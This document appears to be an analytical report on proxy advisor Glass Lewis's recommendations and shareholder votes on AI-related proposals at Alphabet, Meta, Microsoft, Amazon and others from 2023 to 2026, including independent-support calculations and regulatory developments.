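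Glass Lewis accepted that Alphabet disclosed a lot. The company reported blocking or removing 5.1 billion bad advertisements in 2024, and in 2023 it published a civil rights audit by the law firm WilmerHale, which covered targeted advertising. Glass Lewis still considered the subject a material risk that could lead to fines, lawsuits or government intervention. Advertising provides more than three quarters of Alphabet's revenue, and the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Glass Lewis concluded that Alphabet was not addressing the subject satisfactorily and that an independent review would serve shareholders better.

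Glass Lewis made a better case for the size of the risk than for the gap in disclosure. It dismissed the WilmerHale audit as addressing targeted advertising only briefly, but its own summary of the audit shows that the auditors examined Google's data collection, targeting rules and user controls, interviewed staff and made recommendations. The disclosure may still have a gap, because the audit seems to have dealt mostly with policies and processes, while SHARE asked about actual effects on people, a distinction Glass Lewis did not draw.

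Some of Glass Lewis's evidence was also only loosely relevant. It cited a federal judge's April 2025 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in parts of the online advertising market. The ruling poses a serious financial risk, but it concerns competition, and a human rights assessment would be unlikely to reduce that risk. Glass Lewis had more relevant evidence in reports that Google and Meta had secretly aimed an advertising campaign at teenagers, and in US housing officials' scrutiny of Google's advertising for possible discrimination.

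### A new committee and a revised charter

In May 2024, the AFL-CIO asked Amazon to create a committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of AI. The committee would be able to meet employees, customers and suppliers, and to hire its own experts. Glass Lewis opposed the proposal, which received 9.7% of the vote.

About two weeks later, Glass Lewis supported a different prescriptive proposal at Alphabet. Trillium Asset Management wanted the board to amend its audit committee's charter to make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles. The proposal received 7.4% of the vote.

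Glass Lewis has not publicly explained its recommendation on the Amazon proposal. The common explanation is that it found the proposal too prescriptive, but that wording comes from Cave and colleagues, who say only that the proposal could be seen as "overly prescriptive". If Glass Lewis opposed all prescriptive proposals, it would also have opposed Trillium's.

The two proposals differed, though, in that the AFL-CIO wanted a new body with its own powers, while Trillium wanted to add a duty to an existing committee. Trillium's request was also close to Glass Lewis's 2025 policy on board oversight of AI. That policy leaves decisions about committees to companies, which probably counted against the AFL-CIO's proposal, although Trillium's also took the choice away from the board by naming the audit committee.

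The AFL-CIO's evidence was thin too. In the summary published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, it based its case on Amazon's leading role in AI and on general dangers, such as military uses and discrimination in hiring. It did not identify anything that Amazon's existing committees had failed to do. Trillium could at least point to published principles and ask who on the board was checking that the company followed them.

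Whether a proposal asks for disclosure or prescribes action is therefore only a rough guide to Glass Lewis's advice. By FTI's count, Glass Lewis supported 16 of the 18 proposals for a report and one of the two prescriptive ones, but two cases are too few to establish a rule. It also opposed some requests for reports, including the 2023 misinformation proposal at Microsoft and one asking the restaurant chain Chipotle to report on how AI and automation would affect its workers.

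Cave and colleagues also attribute the low votes on the two prescriptive proposals to investors' dislike of being prescriptive. The votes at Alphabet suggest that the subject mattered too. In 2023, Harrington asked for an independent assessment of how well the audit committee oversaw major risks, including AI. Glass Lewis supported this disclosure proposal, but it received only 8.4%, hardly more than Trillium's. An earlier Trillium proposal, which requested a report on Alphabet's algorithms, received 17.0% that year. Investors seem to have cared more about what Alphabet's systems do than about which directors oversee them.

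Glass Lewis addresses the issue most directly in its article on the 2026 votes, though there it is explaining how investors voted, not its own advice. It says investors are reluctant to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and proposed a sensible solution. Another proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI received 3.7% support that year. Glass Lewis suggests that investors may have worried about overloading audit committees with new risks, an objection that applies equally to the charter amendment it supported in 2024.

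## How shareholders voted and how far the advice mattered

Shareholders voted down all 20 AI proposals that reached a ballot at US companies between January 2023 and June 2024. Glass Lewis had backed 17 of them, by Cave and colleagues' count. It opposed the other three, which were the misinformation report at Microsoft, the new committee at Amazon, and the Teamsters union's request at Chipotle for a report on AI and workers. The Chipotle proposal received 18.6% of the vote.

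Sixteen of the 20 votes were at the five big tech companies, and Glass Lewis backed 14 of those. Its Proxy Papers for Microsoft's 2024 meeting and Alphabet's 2025 meeting cover six more AI proposals. It supported four of those, bringing the total to 18 out of 22. This count leaves out the 2025 votes at Apple, Amazon and Meta, as well as Microsoft's December 2025 meeting.

ISS's advice is harder to trace. Cave and colleagues found it for only seven of the 20 proposals. ISS backed six of these and opposed the seventh, the 2023 misinformation proposal at Microsoft, for the same reason as Glass Lewis. Open MIC records ISS's advice on two more, the 2024 misinformation proposals at Meta and Alphabet, both of which ISS supported. Glass Lewis gave the same advice as ISS on all nine, which makes it difficult to tell what effect Glass Lewis's advice had by itself.

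### Removing the founders' votes

The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares that carry ten votes each. In 2024, executives and directors controlled 53.3% of the votes at Alphabet and 61.1% at Meta. If Meta's executives and directors had opposed a proposal and every other shareholder had voted for it, it would have received only 38.9% of the vote.

Independent support corrects for this by taking the insiders' votes out of the total. The calculation assumes that insiders all voted against, which is reasonable when the board has recommended doing so:

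Independent support = votes for ÷ (votes for + votes against − insiders' votes)

The misinformation proposal at Alphabet received 17.6% of the vote in 2024. Insiders held 53.3% of the votes and outsiders 46.7%. If every vote was cast and all the support came from outsiders, independent support was 17.6 ÷ 46.7, or 37.7%. On the same assumptions, independent support at Meta, where the same proposal received 16.7% and outsiders held 38.9% of the votes, was 16.7 ÷ 38.9, or 42.9%.

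Open MIC, which co-filed the proposals, gives higher figures of 45.7% for Alphabet and 53.6% for Meta. Its figures are probably higher because many outside shareholders don't vote, so insiders cast an even larger share of the votes. If outsiders cast about 71% of their votes, the formula comes within a few tenths of a percentage point of Open MIC's figure at both companies. Open MIC's figures look sound, since one plausible turnout fits both.

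A majority of Meta's outside shareholders who voted probably wanted the report. The proposal still might not have passed under a rule of one vote per share, because the founder's shares would also have counted. With 53.6% of outsiders in favour, it would have passed only if insiders held less than about 7% of the votes cast. Glass Lewis puts the founders' economic stake at under 20% in each company, which is too imprecise to show whether the proposal would have passed.

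In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, a study for Morningstar Sustainalytics, Stewart and Meng (2025) made this adjustment for 15 AI proposals voted on between December 2023 and March 2025. They also excluded the votes of strategic investors. The table adds Glass Lewis's advice to their results.

| Proposal | Glass Lewis | All votes | Independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, misinformation, 2024 | For | 17% | 54% |
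| Alphabet, targeted advertising, 2024 | For | 19% | 48% |
| Alphabet, misinformation, 2024 | For | 18% | 46% |
| Meta, targeted advertising, 2024 | For | 14% | 46% |
| Netflix, use of AI, 2024 | For | 43% | 43% |
| Apple, use of AI, 2024 | For | 38% | 38% |
| Microsoft, training data, 2024 | For | 36% | 36% |
| Warner Bros. Discovery, use of AI, 2024 | For | 24% | 24% |
| Microsoft, misinformation, 2023 | Against | 21% | 21% |
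| Microsoft, misinformation, 2024 | For | 19% | 19% |
| Alphabet, audit committee charter, 2024 | For | 7% | 19% |
| Chipotle, effects on workers, 2024 | Against | 19% | 19% |
| Apple, training data, 2025 | Not public | 12% | 12% |
| Amazon, new AI committee, 2024 | Against | 10% | 11% |
| Microsoft, AI for oil and gas, 2024 | Against | 10% | 10% |

Netflix's proposal received the highest share of all votes, but four proposals at Meta and Alphabet did better among independent shareholders.

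Independent support for the AI proposals averaged 30%, compared with 16% for 400 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. Support for the AI proposals fell from an average of 34% across the 11 votes in that year to 19% across the four later votes.

### The largest investors

BlackRock supported one of the 15 proposals, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. These three asset managers cast about a quarter of the votes at the average large US company, according to Lux and colleagues. If they all vote against a proposal, it needs two thirds of the remaining votes to pass.

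BlackRock voted for only one proposal, the request for a human rights assessment of targeted advertising at Alphabet, which it thought might speed up the company's progress. It opposed nearly the same request at Meta because it considered Meta's disclosure sufficient or improving.

Other investors supported AI proposals much more often. The 20 US managers in Stewart and Meng's sample backed 30% of them on average, and the 15 European managers backed 77%. Fidelity, MFS and Principal each supported more than 70%, so size and nationality don't fully explain the differences. Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea supported every AI proposal they voted on.

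Asset managers that voted against the proposals usually said the company's policies or disclosure were already good enough. Stewart and Meng found none that called the subject immaterial. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether companies disclosed enough, which is also the more debatable part of Glass Lewis's two-part test.

### Whether the advice moved votes

The ten proposals in the table that Glass Lewis backed averaged 37% independent support, and the four it opposed averaged 15%. Glass Lewis backed all seven that reached 30%. But this pattern could appear even if its advice changed no votes, since a well-argued request about a serious risk should appeal to both advisors and investors.

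Microsoft's misinformation votes are a better test, because the request stayed much the same while Glass Lewis switched from opposing it to supporting it. Shareholder support fell from 21% in 2023 to 19% in 2024. If Glass Lewis's advice moved many votes by itself, support should have risen.

By the 2024 vote, Microsoft had also published its first transparency report on responsible AI. Aberdeen, a British asset manager, welcomed the report while opposing the proposal for a second time. Legal & General also voted against and called Microsoft a leader in disclosure on the subject. Aviva voted in favour and, like Glass Lewis, pointed to a lack of reporting on whether the safeguards worked. Two other AI proposals on the ballot also competed for shareholders' attention.

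The largest unknown is what ISS advised in 2024, which neither Open MIC nor Stewart and Meng record. ISS opposed the Microsoft proposal in 2023. My guess is that it may have done so again, because the 19% result is much closer to the 2023 vote, when both advisors were opposed, than to the votes at Alphabet and Meta, where both were in favour. If so, Glass Lewis's switch to supporting the proposal could have won it some votes, which it then lost because Microsoft's disclosure had improved. If ISS also switched to supporting it, the fall in support is stronger evidence that the advice mattered little.

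The training-data proposal at the same 2024 meeting received 36% of the vote, although Glass Lewis supported both it and the misinformation proposal and made the weaker case for the training-data one. Investors distinguished between the two. Aberdeen backed the training-data report because it thought Microsoft had not given a detailed strategy for its pledge to prevent copyright infringement. Aviva did the opposite and supported only the misinformation report.

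Some managers seem to borrow their reasoning. Allianz and Legal & General both said they voted for the proposal at Chipotle because more disclosure would help the company retain and recruit workers. Their published reasons match almost word for word, including a remark about labour risks. Both most likely took the text from the same advisor. The text can't have come from Glass Lewis's benchmark advice, which was to vote against.

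Research on advisors' influence is more extensive, but it mostly concerns ISS and subjects other than AI. In the studies that Lux and colleagues review, the influence is large for some investors and small for others:

- Paul Rose of Ohio State University identified 114 institutional investors, with $5 trillion in assets, whose votes in 2020 matched the advice of ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time. About 95% of ballot items are routine, so such an investor could still have departed from the advice on up to a tenth of the contested ones.
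- Copland, Larcker and Tayan studied 713 institutional investors' votes on executive pay. They cast 95.3% of their shares in favour when ISS supported the pay plan and 67.6% when it did not.
- Heath and colleagues looked at cases where ISS and management disagreed. Index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time, and the three largest managers did so more often.

ISS's advice can't explain the whole gap of almost 28 percentage points on pay, because ISS presumably objects to worse pay plans, which would get less support anyway. Brav, Cain and Zytnick tried to separate the two effects by comparing institutions with individual investors, few of whom see ISS's reports. When ISS opposed management, support fell by 50.7 percentage points among institutions and by 1.8 points among individuals. Lux and colleagues take this as evidence that the advice itself drives votes. It probably does to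 some extent, but individuals are an imperfect comparison because they may trust management more than a pension fund does, or spend less time on the ballot.

In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave an AI model the text of shareholder proposals, the boards' replies and ISS's guidelines, and asked it to recommend a vote. The model agreed with ISS on 75% of proposals. Where it recommended voting in favour, shareholder support was higher, even after Lee and Souther controlled for ISS's actual advice. The same held among funds that regularly depart from ISS. This suggests that investors respond to the content of a proposal as well as to ISS's advice, although the study covers votes only up to 2021.

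Glass Lewis probably has less influence on votes than ISS because it has fewer clients. It says that most of its clients already vote by their own custom policies or one of its thematic policies, so its benchmark advice on AI doesn't automatically decide their votes, though they may still use it as research. The evidence on the AI proposals is consistent with an effect of a few percentage points, and nothing suggests that Glass Lewis could have carried a proposal over 50%.

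### The 2026 votes

Glass Lewis reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The 2024 figure is doubtful, because the eight AI votes that Cave and colleagues list at these companies that year averaged only 15%, and none exceeded 19.1%. Glass Lewis may have counted a different set of proposals, so the fall since 2024 was perhaps less steep than its figures suggest.

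Part of the decline comes from a change in what filers asked for. A proposal for Amazon to set up an advisory council on AI with a focus on workers received 0.001% of the vote, which lowers any average that includes it. Support was steadier for proposals that returned from 2025. Support for NLPC's request on training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Excluding the founders' votes, at least 26% of votes at each company supported it in 2026.

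The most popular AI proposal of the year, which asked Amazon how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets, received 18.4% support, down from 20.1% in 2025. Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 4* (2026), which covers the whole market, lists 11 AI proposals with average support of 8.9%, none of which passed. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 23.6%, almost the same as the year before. That average partly reflects a surge in governance proposals, and none of the 145 environmental and social proposals won a majority.

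Fewer proposals reached Amazon's ballot after SEC staff stopped ruling on exclusions. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis's reviews of the 2026 votes don't include its own advice on the AI proposals, so they provide no new evidence about its influence.

### The end of the single recommendation

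Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would stop issuing one standard recommendation on each ballot item. The decision followed Republican criticism of its stance on diversity and the environment, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). The firm has since delayed the change by eight months, to September 2027. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework* confirms that the benchmark policy stays in place for the 2027 voting season, with limited revisions.

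Clients will then receive research from up to four perspectives. Business Fundamentals will be more lenient on governance where a company has delivered strong returns, and Foundational Governance will apply only core governance standards. Global Stewardship will add scrutiny of financially material sustainability risks, and Sustainability Focused will also include risks that may become material only later. Glass Lewis has dropped two perspectives it considered in 2025, one aligned with management and one for active owners, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026).

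Meridian, which advises companies on pay, expects the four perspectives to agree on most governance questions and to differ on environmental and social ones, so AI proposals could split them. Meridian also expects US index funds and public pension funds to rely mainly on Foundational Governance, so that perspective's treatment of AI disclosure may matter most. If Microsoft keeps its usual December date, its 2027 meeting will be the first among the five companies to fall under the new system. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would follow in spring 2028.

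In September 2026, Glass Lewis announced a merger with Clarity AI, a provider of sustainability data, and the combined firm will have its AI centre in Madrid (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

Pressure on proxy advisors in the United States has continued but has so far produced few binding results. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisors and consider making them disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. In January 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), a senior SEC official questioned whether an investment manager that routinely follows an advisor's standard recommendations is meeting its duty to clients. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, which together manage over $7 trillion, announced they were replacing outside advisors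 with their own AI-driven systems.

Texas passed a law imposing new disclosure duties on advisors, but a federal court blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis in August 2025, with a trial set for February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Glass Lewis announces end to benchmark recommendations*. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that it did not plan to take antitrust action, Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement* reports. The department raised concerns about concentration in the market as a whole.

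In September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals, which could affect AI votes more than any of these measures (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The rule was still in place on 1 December, when McRitchie published *Lobby Day* (2026), which contains talking points for shareholders urging Congress to oppose the change. Without the rule, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether an AI proposal reaches the ballot.
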